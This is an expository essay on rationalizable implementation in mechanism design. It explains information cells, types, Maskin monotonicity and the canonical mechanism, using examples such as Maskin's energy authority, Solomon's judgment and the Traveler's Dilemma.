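# Rationalizable Implementation When Agents Know Only Part of the State

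## The planner's problem and the idea of a rationalizable outcome

Implementation theory in economics studies how to reach a collective goal when the right choice depends on facts that the participants know but the person who sets the rules, called the planner, does not. For example, an auctioneer may want to sell a painting to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know what they would pay. The planner must design a game in which people's own interests lead them to the right result. Much of the theory assumes that the participants reach an equilibrium. Rationalizable implementation assumes only that the participants are rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The problem becomes harder when the participants themselves know only some of the facts.

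### States, rules and mechanisms

Suppose a homeowner and a contractor agree on a renovation and want the final price to reflect how the work went. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, points out that both parties may know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, yet no court can verify it. A clause that cuts the price after ten missed days is therefore worth little in a dispute. The judge can see what each party declares, however, so the contract can set a price for every pair of declarations. The question is whether self-interested parties will make declarations that lead to the price they had in mind.

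A *state* describes everything relevant to the choice, above all the agents' preferences, and exactly one state is true. The *planner* designs the procedure and knows which states are possible but not which one is true. (In the renovation, the two parties act as their own planner, and the court only enforces what they signed.) The planner's goal is a *social choice function*, or *rule*, f that gives the desired outcome f(θ) in each state θ. A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages for each agent and a function g that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages, or message profile. The agents choose their messages without seeing one another's.

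The function g may also select a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Agents compare lotteries by expected utility, so if an agent's utility is 3 from gas heating and 2 from oil, a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 2.5. Utilities therefore determine both how an agent ranks outcomes and which gambles the agent would accept in place of a sure outcome.

Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, his Nobel prize lecture, gives an example small enough to follow in full. An energy authority must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 they care mostly about the present, and in state 2 about the future. Alice wants convenience and Bob wants safety, which gives these rankings, best first:

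| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| The authority's rule | oil | gas |

Alice and Bob know the state but the authority does not, and asking them does not reveal it. Under the obvious mechanism, the authority picks oil if both report state 1, picks gas if both report state 2, and tosses a coin between the two if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore always tosses the coin and picks the right source half the time.

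Maskin's second mechanism does not ask about the state at all. Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice expects Left, so she picks Top to get oil rather than nuclear. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob expects Bottom, so he picks Right to get gas rather than nuclear. The authority gets oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The table of outcomes is the same in both states, but the agents' preferences differ, so the same mechanism creates a different game in each state.

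### Partial and full implementation

To predict what a mechanism achieves, the planner needs a theory of how agents play it. A message is a *best reply* to a belief about the other agents' messages if no other message gives the sender higher expected utility under that belief. A message profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if each agent's message is a best reply to the messages the others actually send. Equilibrium is one theory of play, and rationalizability, defined below, is another. The *solutions* of a theory in a given state are the message profiles consistent with it in that state.

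*Partial implementation* requires that in every state some solution gives the outcome the rule prescribes. *Full implementation* requires that in every state a solution exists and every solution gives the prescribed outcome. Serrano defines it as requiring the set of solution outcomes to equal the set the rule selects.

A small change to the first energy mechanism shows why the stronger requirement matters. Suppose that when the two reports differ, the authority supplies no energy instead of tossing a coin, and that both consumers rank this outcome last in both states. Honest reporting is now a Nash equilibrium in each state, because a consumer who lies alone causes a blackout. The mechanism therefore partially implements the rule. But in state 1 it is also an equilibrium for both to report state 2. If Alice reports state 2, Bob does better to match her than to cause a blackout, even though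 the outcome is then gas, the source he likes least. Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, sets out to eliminate "bad" equilibria like this one.

The planner has little assurance that agents will report honestly in the blackout mechanism, even though Serrano notes that telling the truth is a focal point in many mechanisms and that agents may learn to do it. Alice prefers gas in both states and would gain from a reputation for always reporting state 2, while Bob would gain just as much from the opposite reputation. A planner who relies on partial implementation is assuming that neither of them succeeds in building such a reputation.

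### Rational play without correct beliefs

Xiong separates two assumptions behind Nash equilibrium. The first is that agents choose best replies to their beliefs about one another, and that this is common knowledge. The second is that their beliefs are correct. Rationalizability keeps only the first assumption.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the idea independently and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim argues that equilibrium does not follow from rationality, because an agent who moves once, without knowing what the others do, can only optimise against expectations, and nothing in a single play of the game corrects a wrong expectation. Repetition does not help, he argues, because agents who know they will meet again are playing a larger game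 with the same problem. He grants that equilibrium is a sensible forecast when the agents have talked beforehand and settled on a profile, or when everybody recognises one profile as the obvious one. But when a game has several equilibria, as the blackout mechanism does, agents may expect different ones.

The *rationalizable* messages are those that survive repeated deletion. The first round deletes every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' messages. Each later round deletes every message that is not a best reply to any belief about the messages that remain, until there is nothing left to delete. An exercise in *Rationalizability*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, illustrates the procedure. One agent chooses among a1 to a4 and the other among b1 to b4. Each cell lists the first agent's utility, then the other's.

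| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a2 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| a3 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 10, 1 |
| a4 | 0, 5 | 5, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 10 |

1. Message b2 goes first. Playing b1 with probability 0.4 and b3 with probability 0.6 earns the second agent 1.2, 2.4, 2.8 or 3.2, depending on the row, against 1, 2, 2 or 3 from b2. Whatever the second agent believes, then, b1 or b3 must do better than b2. Every other message is a best reply to something.
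2. Message a4 was worth playing only against b2. With b2 gone, a2 earns more than a4 in every remaining column.
3. Message b4 was attractive only because of the 10 it earns against a4. Now it earns 1 in every row, and the same mixture of b1 and b3 beats it.
4. Message a3 loses the column in which it earned 10, and a2 is better in both columns that are left.

The messages a1, a2, b1 and b3 remain, and no further deletion is possible. The first agent plays a1 when expecting b3, and the second plays b3 when expecting a2. The first plays a2 when expecting b1, and the second plays b1 when expecting a1. This cycle of beliefs supports all four messages, and nobody in it expects an irrational move.

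Both messages in the profile (a1, b1) are rationalizable, but the profile is not an equilibrium. The first agent chose a1 expecting b3 and gets 0, where a2 would have given 3. In each of the other three surviving profiles, one agent likewise regrets the choice. The game's only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with a1 played with probability 4/7 and b1 with probability 1/4. Bernheim's example has a similar cycle of best responses around an equilibrium in pure strategies. There the agents would have some reason to avoid the equilibrium, because it gives each of them 3, while the cycle gives 3.5 on average if neither is the better guesser.

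Each round of deletion requires one more layer of knowledge about rationality. The first round requires only that the agents are rational, the second that they also know this of each other, and so on. In another of the MIT exercises, two people pick arrival times from 0 to 100, each wanting to come slightly before the other, and deletion removes one time per round until only 0 is left. That prediction takes a hundred rounds, and it no longer follows if there is doubt at any layer. The four rounds above require much less knowledge. According to *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Tan and Werlang (1984) and Bernheim (1985) proved that rationalizability, the limit of this process, is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

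Many mechanisms in this literature have infinitely many messages, so Xiong defines the rationalizable messages directly, as the largest collection of message sets, one for each agent, in which every message is a best reply to some belief about which messages in their sets the other agents will send. With three or more agents, the rationalizable messages can also depend on whether an agent may think that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim ruled this out on the ground that independent choices cannot affect each other. Xiong allows any joint belief, which eliminates fewer messages.

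### Outcomes that a mechanism rationalises

Given a mechanism and a state θ, an outcome x is *rationalised* at θ if some profile of messages, each rationalizable for its sender at θ, produces x. The beliefs that justify these messages need not be consistent with each other or with what the other agents actually do. A mechanism fully implements the rule f in rationalizable messages if, in every state θ, f(θ) is the only rationalised outcome. Xiong writes this as g[S(θ)] = {f(θ)}, where S(θ) is the set of rationalizable message profiles at θ.

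The blackout mechanism does worse on the rationalizability test than on the equilibrium test. If each consumer is sure of the other's report, the equilibria give oil or gas. But Alice may report state 2 because she believes Bob will too, while Bob reports state 1 because he believes Alice will too. Both reports are rationalizable, and the result is a blackout. Three outcomes are therefore rationalizable in each state, and the authority wants only one of them. Maskin's two-by-two table passes the test. In state 1, the first round of deletion removes Right and the second removes Bottom, which leaves oil. In state 2, the rounds remove Top and then Left, which leaves gas.

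Every message in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, so a mechanism that passes this test has no bad equilibria either. A mechanism can have a single rationalizable outcome and still fail, because that outcome may be the wrong one. Serrano retells the judgment of Solomon as an example. Two women, Ann and Beth, claim a baby, and each must say who the mother is. If they agree, the woman they name gets the child, and if they disagree, Solomon will have it cut in half. Suppose Ann is the mother. In this version, Beth would rather see the child cut than given to Ann, so she does better by naming herself whatever Ann says. Ann would rather lose the child than see it killed, so once she rules out Beth naming her, she names Beth. The only rationalizable outcome therefore gives the baby to the wrong woman. Solomon gave it to Ann anyway, and Serrano says Solomon cheated because he changed the mechanism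 while the women were playing it.

### Cells and types

So far every agent has known the state. Now an agent may know only part of it. An agent's *information cell* is the set of states that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one. Each agent's cells form a partition, so every state lies in exactly one of them. If there are two states, 1 and 2, and Alice can tell them apart but Bob cannot, Alice's cells are {1} and {2}, and Bob's only cell is {1, 2}.

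An agent's cell shows which states the agent can rule out, but not how likely the agent thinks the remaining states are, or what the others know. A *type* is an agent's private information together with the resulting beliefs about the other agents' types. One type of Bob might think both states equally likely and be certain that Alice knows which is true, while another might doubt that she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces models built on sets of possible states to Robert Aumann and types to John Harsanyi.

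Under *complete information* each cell holds one state, and an agent can be uncertain only about what the others will do. Under partial knowledge some cells hold several states, so an agent may also be unsure how much it values the outcomes. Maskin's table worked in state 1 because Bob had no reason to choose Right. If Bob cannot tell the states apart and thinks state 2 is likely, Right becomes a best reply, because he expects Alice to choose Bottom in state 2 and prefers gas to nuclear. Alice, who knows that the state is 1, can no longer count on him to choose Left. If she expects Right, she chooses Bottom, and the authority gets gas in the state where it wanted oil.

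## The true state and the states each agent considers possible

One of three pipes under a shared house leaks, and the planner must decide which to dig up. The number of the state is the number of the leaking pipe. Each of three residents has checked a single pipe. A resident who finds the leak knows the state, and one who finds a dry pipe still has two states to choose between. The residents' information cells are therefore:

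| Agent | Pipe checked | Cell after finding the leak | Cell after finding a dry pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | {1} | {2, 3} |
| B | 3 | {3} | {1, 2} |
| C | 2 | {2} | {1, 3} |

### What the agents know together and in common

In state 1, A's cell is {1}, B's is {1, 2} and C's is {1, 3}. If the three shared their information honestly, they could rule out every state that any one of them can rule out, leaving only state 1. The *join* of the agents' partitions is the partition they would have after pooling their information. Here its cells are {1}, {2} and {3}, so together the residents always know the state. Any two of them would also know it together. In state 3, for example, A and C have each found a dry pipe, so they can work out that pipe 3 leaks without hearing from B.

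There is much less that all three agents know separately. In state 1, B cannot rule out state 2 and C cannot rule out state 3, so the only thing all three know about the leak is that it is in one of the pipes. A fact that two agents both know need not be common knowledge between them. In state 1, for example, A and B both know that pipe 3 is dry, because B has checked it and A has found the leak elsewhere. A also knows that B knows this. But B cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and in state 2 A would not know that pipe 3 is dry, so B does not know that A knows it.

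Common knowledge has infinitely many such layers, but Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that it is enough to find the *meet* of the partitions, the finest partition that is at least as coarse as every agent's own. (Some writers order partitions the other way round and call this the "join".) Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains the meet with an ant that starts at the true state and can move, any number of times, between states that share a cell in some agent's partition. A claim is common knowledge if it is true in every state the ant can reach. From state 1 the ant gets to state 2 through B's cell {1, 2}, and then to state 3 through A's cell {2, 3}. The meet therefore has one cell, {1, 2, 3}, and the residents have no common knowledge about where the leak is.

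The agents have common knowledge of anything that holds in all three states, including that exactly one of them has found the leak. But the other two do not know who found it. In state 1, B cannot tell whether A or C is the informed one. The planner cannot tell either, and so cannot simply ask the person who knows.

*Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021) studies a setting between these extremes. The state has a public part, which all agents know, and a private part for each agent, which only that agent knows. The designer knows none of them. If every combination of private parts is possible, the meet reveals exactly the public part and the join reveals the whole state.

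The partition model assumes that the agents know one another's partitions. Liang points out that this is less restrictive than it looks, because a state can also describe who has learned what. Suppose A is unsure whether B checked pipe 3. Each of the three states then splits into two, one in which B checked and one in which B did not, and A cannot tell the two apart. It is no longer common knowledge that someone has found the leak, because if pipe 3 leaks and B never looked, nobody has found it, though A and C could still find the answer by elimination in that case.

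Liang also presents Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, which shows how much the difference between common knowledge and many layers of shared knowledge can matter. Two agents each choose a safe or a risky action. Under good conditions, the risky action pays each agent M if both take it, but an agent who takes it alone loses L, which is larger than M. The safe action never loses money, and under bad conditions it pays each agent M if both take it. Bad conditions are more likely. Agent 1 learns the conditions, and if they are good, agent 1's computer emails agent 2. The two computers then keep confirming each other's messages until an email is lost, which happens to each email with a small probability ε.

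After a dozen emails, both agents know that conditions are good, and each knows that the other knows it, through many layers. Yet in the only equilibrium in which agent 1 plays safe under bad conditions, both agents play safe however many emails have arrived:

1. If agent 2 has received nothing, conditions are probably bad and agent 1 is probably playing safe. Agent 2 therefore plays safe.
2. If agent 1 has sent one email and heard nothing back, either the email went astray, with probability ε, or the reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is more likely, so agent 2 is more likely than not to be playing safe. Since L is larger than M, the risk is not worth taking.
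3. The same comparison applies to an agent who has received one email, then two, and so on.

In the ant example, a chain of cells connects every state to the one with bad conditions. A mechanism is also a game, so a planner may have to consider how agents would behave in states that they all know to be false.

### Knowledge and belief

An agent's cell always contains the true state. Liang states this as a property of knowledge, that no agent can know something false. A resident whose cell is {2, 3} does not know which pipe is leaking, but the leak is in pipe 2 or pipe 3.

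A partition also requires agents to draw conclusions from what they do not observe. Suppose A has not checked pipe 1 but would hear it from the bedroom if it leaked. In state 1, A hears the leak and considers only state 1 possible. In the other states, A hears nothing and could conclude that pipe 1 is dry. If A never thinks about the silence, A believes nothing false but still considers all three states possible. The sets {1} and {1, 2, 3} overlap without being equal, so they are not cells of a partition. Dov Samet showed that information takes this form when agents are "ignorant of their own ignorance".

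An agent's beliefs can be false. Suppose B finds pipe 3 dry and is certain the leak is in pipe 2, because that pipe is the oldest. In state 1, B's cell is still {1, 2}, but B gives the true state a probability of zero. This can happen if each agent has their own prior, even when rationality is common knowledge, but not if the agents share a prior that gives every state positive probability and update it correctly.

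### From cells to types

Suppose the residents share a prior of 1/2 for state 1, 1/3 for state 2 and 1/6 for state 3. By Bayes' rule, each of them keeps the probabilities of the states in the cell and divides them by their total. After finding pipe 3 dry, B has 1/2 and 1/3 left, which add up to 5/6, so the new probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. Each cell becomes a type in this way:

| Type | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
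|---|---|---|---|
| A, found the leak | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, found a dry pipe | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B, found the leak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, found a dry pipe | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| C, found the leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, found a dry pipe | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each state determines what every resident has found, so a resident's beliefs about the state are also beliefs about the other residents' types. After finding a dry pipe, B assigns probability 3/5 to A having found the leak and 2/5 to C having found it. Economists call these *interim beliefs* because an agent holds them after receiving private information but before learning anyone else's.

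In state 1, A, B and C assign probabilities 1, 3/5 and 3/4 to pipe 1. Aumann proved that agents with a common prior cannot disagree in this way if their probabilities are common knowledge. If all three announced their probabilities, B and C would learn the answer from A's certainty. But announcing probabilities does not always reveal what the agents know together. Another of Liang's examples has four equally likely states. One agent has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Their cells together identify the state, but both agents give the event {1, 4} probability 1/2 in every state. Neither the agents nor a planner who asked only about that event would learn anything from those probabilities.

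*Interim Rationalizable Implementation of Functions* (Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano, 2020) starts from a list of types and interim beliefs, which need not come from a common prior. In this model, a state is a combination of types, one for each agent. If no resident can tell whether pipe 1 leaks at its north or its south end, the two cases count as a single state. Treating them as one loses nothing, because no mechanism could lead the residents to behave differently in the two cases.

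### States that nobody considers possible

Each resident has two types, so there are eight combinations of types. The three in which exactly one resident has found the leak are the original three states. The other five, in which nobody or more than one resident has found it, are impossible if every inspection was accurate, and every type in the table assigns them probability zero.

Kunimoto and colleagues write T for the set of all combinations and T* for the set of states the planner cares about. T* must contain every combination to which at least one agent's type gives positive probability, and the planner may add others. Two rules are *equivalent* if they prescribe the same outcome at every state in T*. A mechanism counts as implementing a rule if it implements any equivalent one. So in the example, the planner must follow the rule in the three original states but can choose new outcomes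 for the other five combinations.

This freedom is useful because a single false report always produces one of those five. If one resident has found the leak and one of the three lies, then either no residents or two residents report finding a leak. The planner can assign an unattractive outcome to such reports without changing what happens when everyone is honest.

The drawback appears when an agent makes an honest mistake. Suppose pipe 1 leaks but A, inspecting it in poor light, thinks it is dry. All three residents have now found dry pipes, a combination that none of them considers possible. The planner would ideally order a new inspection, but may have replaced that outcome with a month without water to stop whoever finds the leak from hiding it. The residents would then lose their water even though they all reported honestly.

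B's false conviction about the old pipe would not have this effect. In state 1, A has seen the leak and gives the true combination probability 1, so that combination belongs to T* whatever B believes. A combination belongs to T* if at least one agent gives it positive probability, however small. If A gave even a one-in-a-million probability to all three inspections finding no leak, the planner would have to follow the original rule in that case too.

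Kunimoto and colleagues require every rationalizable combination of messages to give the outcome of the equivalent rule throughout T, not just in T*. They note that this is stronger than the usual requirement and say they adopt it to get a clean characterisation. It makes the outcome after an honest mistake predictable, though it may not be what the planner would have wanted. A planner who worries about mistakes can also add the relevant combinations to T*, but this leaves fewer outcomes available to deter lies.

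### A planner who knows something about the state

Up to now the planner has known only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a water meter shows the planner that pipe 3 is dry. The mechanism then needs to work only in states 1 and 2. If the planner announces the reading, residents A and C can always work out which pipe leaks. B learns nothing new about the leak but learns that the other two have located it.

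The planner's own information matters most when agents want the same thing in every state. In Kaushik Basu's Traveler's Dilemma, an airline loses the luggage of two travellers who bought identical antiques. Both know the price but the airline does not. As Dubra, Caffera and Figueroa (2016) explain in *Mechanism Design when players' Preferences and information coincide*, each traveller wants as much money as possible whatever the antique cost, so the airline cannot use differences in preferences to find out the price. If payments depend only on the two claims, the travellers play the same game at every price and have the same rationalizable claims. In Basu's version, the airline pays both travellers the lower claim and moves $2 from the higher claimant to the lower claimant. Each then wants to claim slightly less than the other, and both end up making the lowest claim allowed.

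Shimoji and Schweinzer (2015), in *Implementation without incentive compatibility*, suppose that the airline has some private information about the state. They make the same assumption about the captain in Joseph Conrad's novel *Typhoon*, who has to divide the passengers' money after a storm mixes it up. Giving people what they lost violates *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, the requirement that truthful reporting be a best reply for every type when the others report truthfully. If payment depends only on reports, a claimant gains by asking for more. Existing methods cannot fully implement such a rule. Shimoji and Schweinzer therefore make the outcome depend on the planner's information as well as on the reports, so that an exaggerated claim can have different consequences in different states. For each story they give a condition on the agents' beliefs under which telling the truth is the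 only rationalizable action.

In *Embedded Economics*, Friedman recounts a simpler scheme that someone half remembered as a Conrad plot. The captain knows how much money is in the box but not who owns it. The sailors write down their claims, and if these add up to more than the box holds, the captain throws it overboard. Suppose three sailors own 10, 20 and 30 coins. If the others are honest, the third loses everything by claiming 31 and loses one coin by claiming 29, so honesty is a best reply. But if the sailors know one another's savings, claims of 15, 20 and 25 are also an equilibrium. The first sailor may therefore claim 15, expecting the third to claim 25, while the third claims 30, expecting the first to be honest. Both claims are rationalizable, but with the second sailor's 20 they total 65, so the captain throws the box overboard. Knowing the total is enough to make honesty an equilibrium,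 but the captain needs to know more to make it the only rationalizable choice.

The conditions that achieve this differ from story to story. In an earlier version, *Implementation without Incentive Compatibility* (2012), Shimoji and Schweinzer observe that the conditions depend on the information structure, which suggests that a general theorem would be hard to find.

Dubra and colleagues consider a planner who starts with no information but can occasionally look for some. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim. With a small probability it inspects one claim, usually the higher one, and the inspection rarely reveals anything. A traveller caught lying pays a small fine. Truth-telling is then the only Nash equilibrium. An honest traveller gains nothing by claiming more, because the lower claim sets the payment. If both exaggerate by the same amount, either can claim slightly less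 and be inspected less often. Repeated undercutting rules out every claim above the true price, and neither traveller wants to claim less than the true price.

The planner can make the expected cost as close to zero as they like, but not exactly zero, because without any inspections the travellers could agree on a false price. The argument requires travellers to respond to very small differences in expected fines. Suppose the airline inspects one time in ten, an inspection works one time in ten, the fine is $1 and the higher claimant is twice as likely to be inspected. A traveller who undercuts then saves about a sixth of a cent in expected fines, so the traveller must be willing and able to lower the claim by less than that. The result applies to equilibrium and leaves open what travellers with mistaken expectations would do.

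### A set that contains the true preferences

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how little a planner needs to know to achieve a goal that is impossible without information. A group chooses between the status quo and some alternatives, and money can change hands. Each person's value for the status quo is zero. The *maximal surplus* S is the highest total value that any option offers, so it is never negative. The planner wants three things:

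- The group chooses an option with the highest total value.
- Nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo.
- The group needs no outside subsidy.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that no mechanism can achieve all three in *dominant strategies*, meaning strategies that are best for an agent whatever the others do.

Nakamura's planner prepares a family of mechanisms, each for a set of preference profiles. The sets form a *domain cover*, meaning that every possible profile belongs to at least one of them. Once the preferences are fixed, someone identifies a set that contains the true profile and announces the matching mechanism. Unlike information cells, the sets may overlap. In the example of the pipes, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} would form a cover, and in state 1 either {1, 2} or {1, 3} could be the set identified.

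For n people, Nakamura's *interval cover* has one set for each positive number r. The set contains the profiles in which S is zero or satisfies

(n − 1)r/n ≤ S ≤ r.

With two people, S must lie between r/2 and r, and with ten, it must lie between 0.9r and r, so larger groups require more precise information.

Suppose two landowners disagree about a boundary. Moving it is worth 40 to one and 50 to the other, so S is 90, and r = 100 is a valid choice. Each owner reports a value. If the reports add up to at least 50, the boundary moves and each owner receives the other's reported value minus 50. If both report honestly, the transfers are 0 and −10, and each owner gains 40. An owner's report affects whether the boundary moves, but not the size of that owner's transfer if it does. With an honest report, the boundary moves exactly when the owner does not lose by it, so honesty is a dominant strategy.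 The owners' gains total 80, so 10 of the 90 goes to neither of them.

Nakamura proves that this cover is minimal: no strictly coarser cover makes the three goals achievable, whatever rule or mechanisms the planner uses. The two-person case with r = 100 shows why. Incentives require that when an increase in a person's own value raises S by one unit, that person's gain also rises by one unit. Nobody may lose when S is 50, so each must gain at least 50 when S is 100. The total cannot exceed 100, so each gains exactly 50, and in general each gains S − 50. If the set also included a profile with S = 40, each person would lose 10, and if it included one with S = 110, the two would gain 120 in total, more than the 110 available.

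Requiring the transfers to sum to exactly zero makes the task harder. Nakamura finds that when there are at least three options, including the status quo, a minimal cover for this stricter goal uses the exact value of S. But minimal covers need not be unique, and a cover based on some other fact might be easier to apply.

Suppose again that S is 90. If the mediator sets r at 200, the boundary does not move, because the reports would have to reach 100 for that to happen. If r is 80, the boundary moves but the owners need a subsidy of 10. A mediator who is unsure of S might prefer a high r to avoid a deficit, but among the valid values a higher r leaves the owners with less, and at r = 180 they gain nothing. If the owners report honestly, their reports show afterwards whether r was valid.

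Because honesty is a dominant strategy, the owners need to know only their own values. The residents with the leaking pipe may not know theirs, since the benefit of digging up a pipe depends on what the others have found. The result also does not extend to rationalizable messages. An owner who expects the other to report 200 loses nothing by reporting −100, because the boundary will move anyway. Reporting 200 is also harmless for an owner who expects the other to be honest. Both reports are therefore rationalizable, and each owner may report −100 while expecting 200 from the other. The boundary then stays where it is, and the owners lose a surplus of 90.

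## States a mechanism must treat alike although every agent can tell them apart

The two travellers with the lost antiques both knew the price, but each wanted as much money as possible whatever the price was, so their claims alone could not reveal it. A planner can face a similar problem even when the agents' preferences do change with the state. Suppose information is complete, so every agent knows the state. Whether a mechanism can use that knowledge depends on how preferences differ between states and on the rule the planner wants to implement.

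### Preference reversals

The *lower contour set* L_i(x, θ) contains every outcome and lottery that agent i likes no more than x in state θ. The *strict* lower contour set contains those that i likes less than x, and the strict upper contour set those that i prefers to x. A rule f satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if, whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, some agent i and some lottery y satisfy

u_i(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_i(y, θ) and u_i(y, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

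In other words, y is in i's lower contour set at θ and in i's strict upper contour set at θ′, so y overtakes f(θ) in i's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′. The energy authority's rule satisfies the condition because coal overtakes oil in Alice's ranking when the state changes from 1 to 2, and coal overtakes gas in Bob's when it changes from 2 to 1.

No mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium unless the rule satisfies this condition. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in state θ that gives f(θ). Every outcome an agent could obtain by changing only their own message is then in that agent's lower contour set. If no agent prefers any of the outcomes they could obtain this way to f(θ) in state θ′, the same messages are also an equilibrium in θ′, so the rule must select f(θ) there too.

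Solomon's rule fails this test. Both women always want the child most, and when Ann is the mother, Beth ranks no outcome below Ann getting the child. If Beth is the mother instead, no outcome overtakes "Ann gets the child" in either woman's ranking, because it is still Ann's favourite and Beth had nothing below it. So any mechanism in which Ann gets the child in equilibrium when she is the mother has the same equilibrium when she is not.

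Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011), in *Rationalizable implementation*, proved that rationalizable implementation requires *strict Maskin monotonicity*, which replaces ≥ with > in Maskin monotonicity. To see why, suppose a message is rationalizable for Alice in state θ. It is a best reply to some belief about the others' rationalizable messages, and since the mechanism implements f, she expects f(θ). If another message gave her a different outcome that she liked equally well, it would also be a best reply to that belief. It would therefore be rationalizable, and the mechanism would have a second rationalizable outcome. So everything else Alice could obtain must be strictly worse for her than f(θ). Xiong notes that strict and ordinary Maskin monotonicity coincide when agents have strict preferences.

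### The canonical mechanism

A numerical example of Xiong's fits the following story. An aunt who lives abroad offers to pay for an outing for three children, Carla, David and Emma. She wants them to go to the park if it is sunny and to the museum if it rains. The children know the weather and whether the film at the cinema is any good, and she knows neither. All three have the same utilities:

| | State 1: sun | State 2: rain, dull film | State 3: rain, good film |
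|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Museum | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cinema | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The aunt's rule | park | museum | museum |

Suppose for now that the film is always good, so that only states 1 and 3 are possible. Most mechanisms for full implementation ask every agent to report the state. Maskin's version, which economists call the *canonical mechanism*, needs at least three agents and works as follows:

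- If all agents report the same state θ, the outcome is f(θ).
- If all but one report θ, the dissenter may choose anything in their own lower contour set L_i(f(θ), θ).
- If the agents disagree more widely, whoever has named the largest positive integer may choose any outcome.

Agents send their messages only once, so each message includes a choice for every case.

Honesty is an equilibrium because an agent who dissents alone can obtain only things they like no more than f(θ). Suppose that it is sunny but all three children report rain and a good film. The outcome would be the museum, which they like least. Carla can dissent and ask for the park. The mechanism allows this because, if the other two were telling the truth, she would like the park less than the museum. Her request is therefore credible evidence that they are lying. An agent in this position is called a *whistle-blower*. Other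 papers use other names. For example, *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) also calls the whistle-blower a "test agent" and calls the lottery y a "test allocation".

Maskin monotonicity guarantees a whistle-blower whenever the agents agree on a state with the wrong outcome, but it does not eliminate bad equilibria in which they disagree. In state 3, for example, Carla and David could report sun while Emma reports rain and asks for the cinema. The mechanism allows her request because in state 1 she would like the cinema less than the park. In state 3 the cinema is everyone's favourite, so nobody would want to change anything. Maskin rules out such cases with a further condition, *no veto power*, which requires the rule to choose an outcome if it is the favourite of all agents but one. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that the two conditions together are sufficient for Nash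 implementation with three or more agents. The aunt's rule violates *no veto power* because she does not want to pay for the cinema even when all the children prefer it.

Bergemann and colleagues change the mechanism so that an agent who expects disagreement never has a best reply. A dissenter now names a lottery y and a positive integer n. The mechanism gives y with probability (n − 1)/n and a worse fallback with probability 1/n. Suppose it is sunny, the other two children report state 3, and the fallback is a coin toss between museum and park. If Carla asks for the park, she gets 1 with n = 1, 1.5 with n = 2 and 1.9 with n = 10. A larger integer is always better. The same holds under wider disagreement, where the fallback is never anyone's favourite.

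A message can therefore be a best reply only if its sender is certain that everyone will agree. If the children might agree on a false state, the whistle-blower would gain by objecting, so deletion removes the whistle-blower's false report. After that, nobody else can expect agreement on the false state, so deletion removes their false reports too, leaving only truthful ones.

The argument requires a fallback that is worse for an agent than the outcome the rule selects. *No worst alternative* ensures that one exists, because the rule then never gives an agent their worst outcome. Bergemann and colleagues show that, for three or more agents and a responsive rule with no worst alternative, strict Maskin monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary.

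### A rule that gives two states the same outcome

Now suppose that the film may also be dull. The aunt's rule is no longer responsive, because it prescribes the museum in both state 2 and state 3. In state 2, the museum is the children's favourite, so nobody has a reason to dissent if they all report 2 or if they all report 3. Both sets of reports are equilibria and both give the right outcome, so the rule works if the aunt can rely on the children to play an equilibrium.

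But Carla and Emma may report 2 because each expects everyone to report 2, while David reports 3 because he expects everyone to report 3. All these reports are rationalizable. The mechanism treats David as a dissenter and may send the children to the park in the rain. Strict Maskin monotonicity does not help, since it provides a whistle-blower only against reports that lead to a different outcome.

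The remedy is to merge states 2 and 3, so that any mixture of reports of the two counts as agreement. In general, the planner divides the states into sets and treats reports of states in the same set as identical. All states in a set must have the same outcome, though states with the same outcome can be in different sets.

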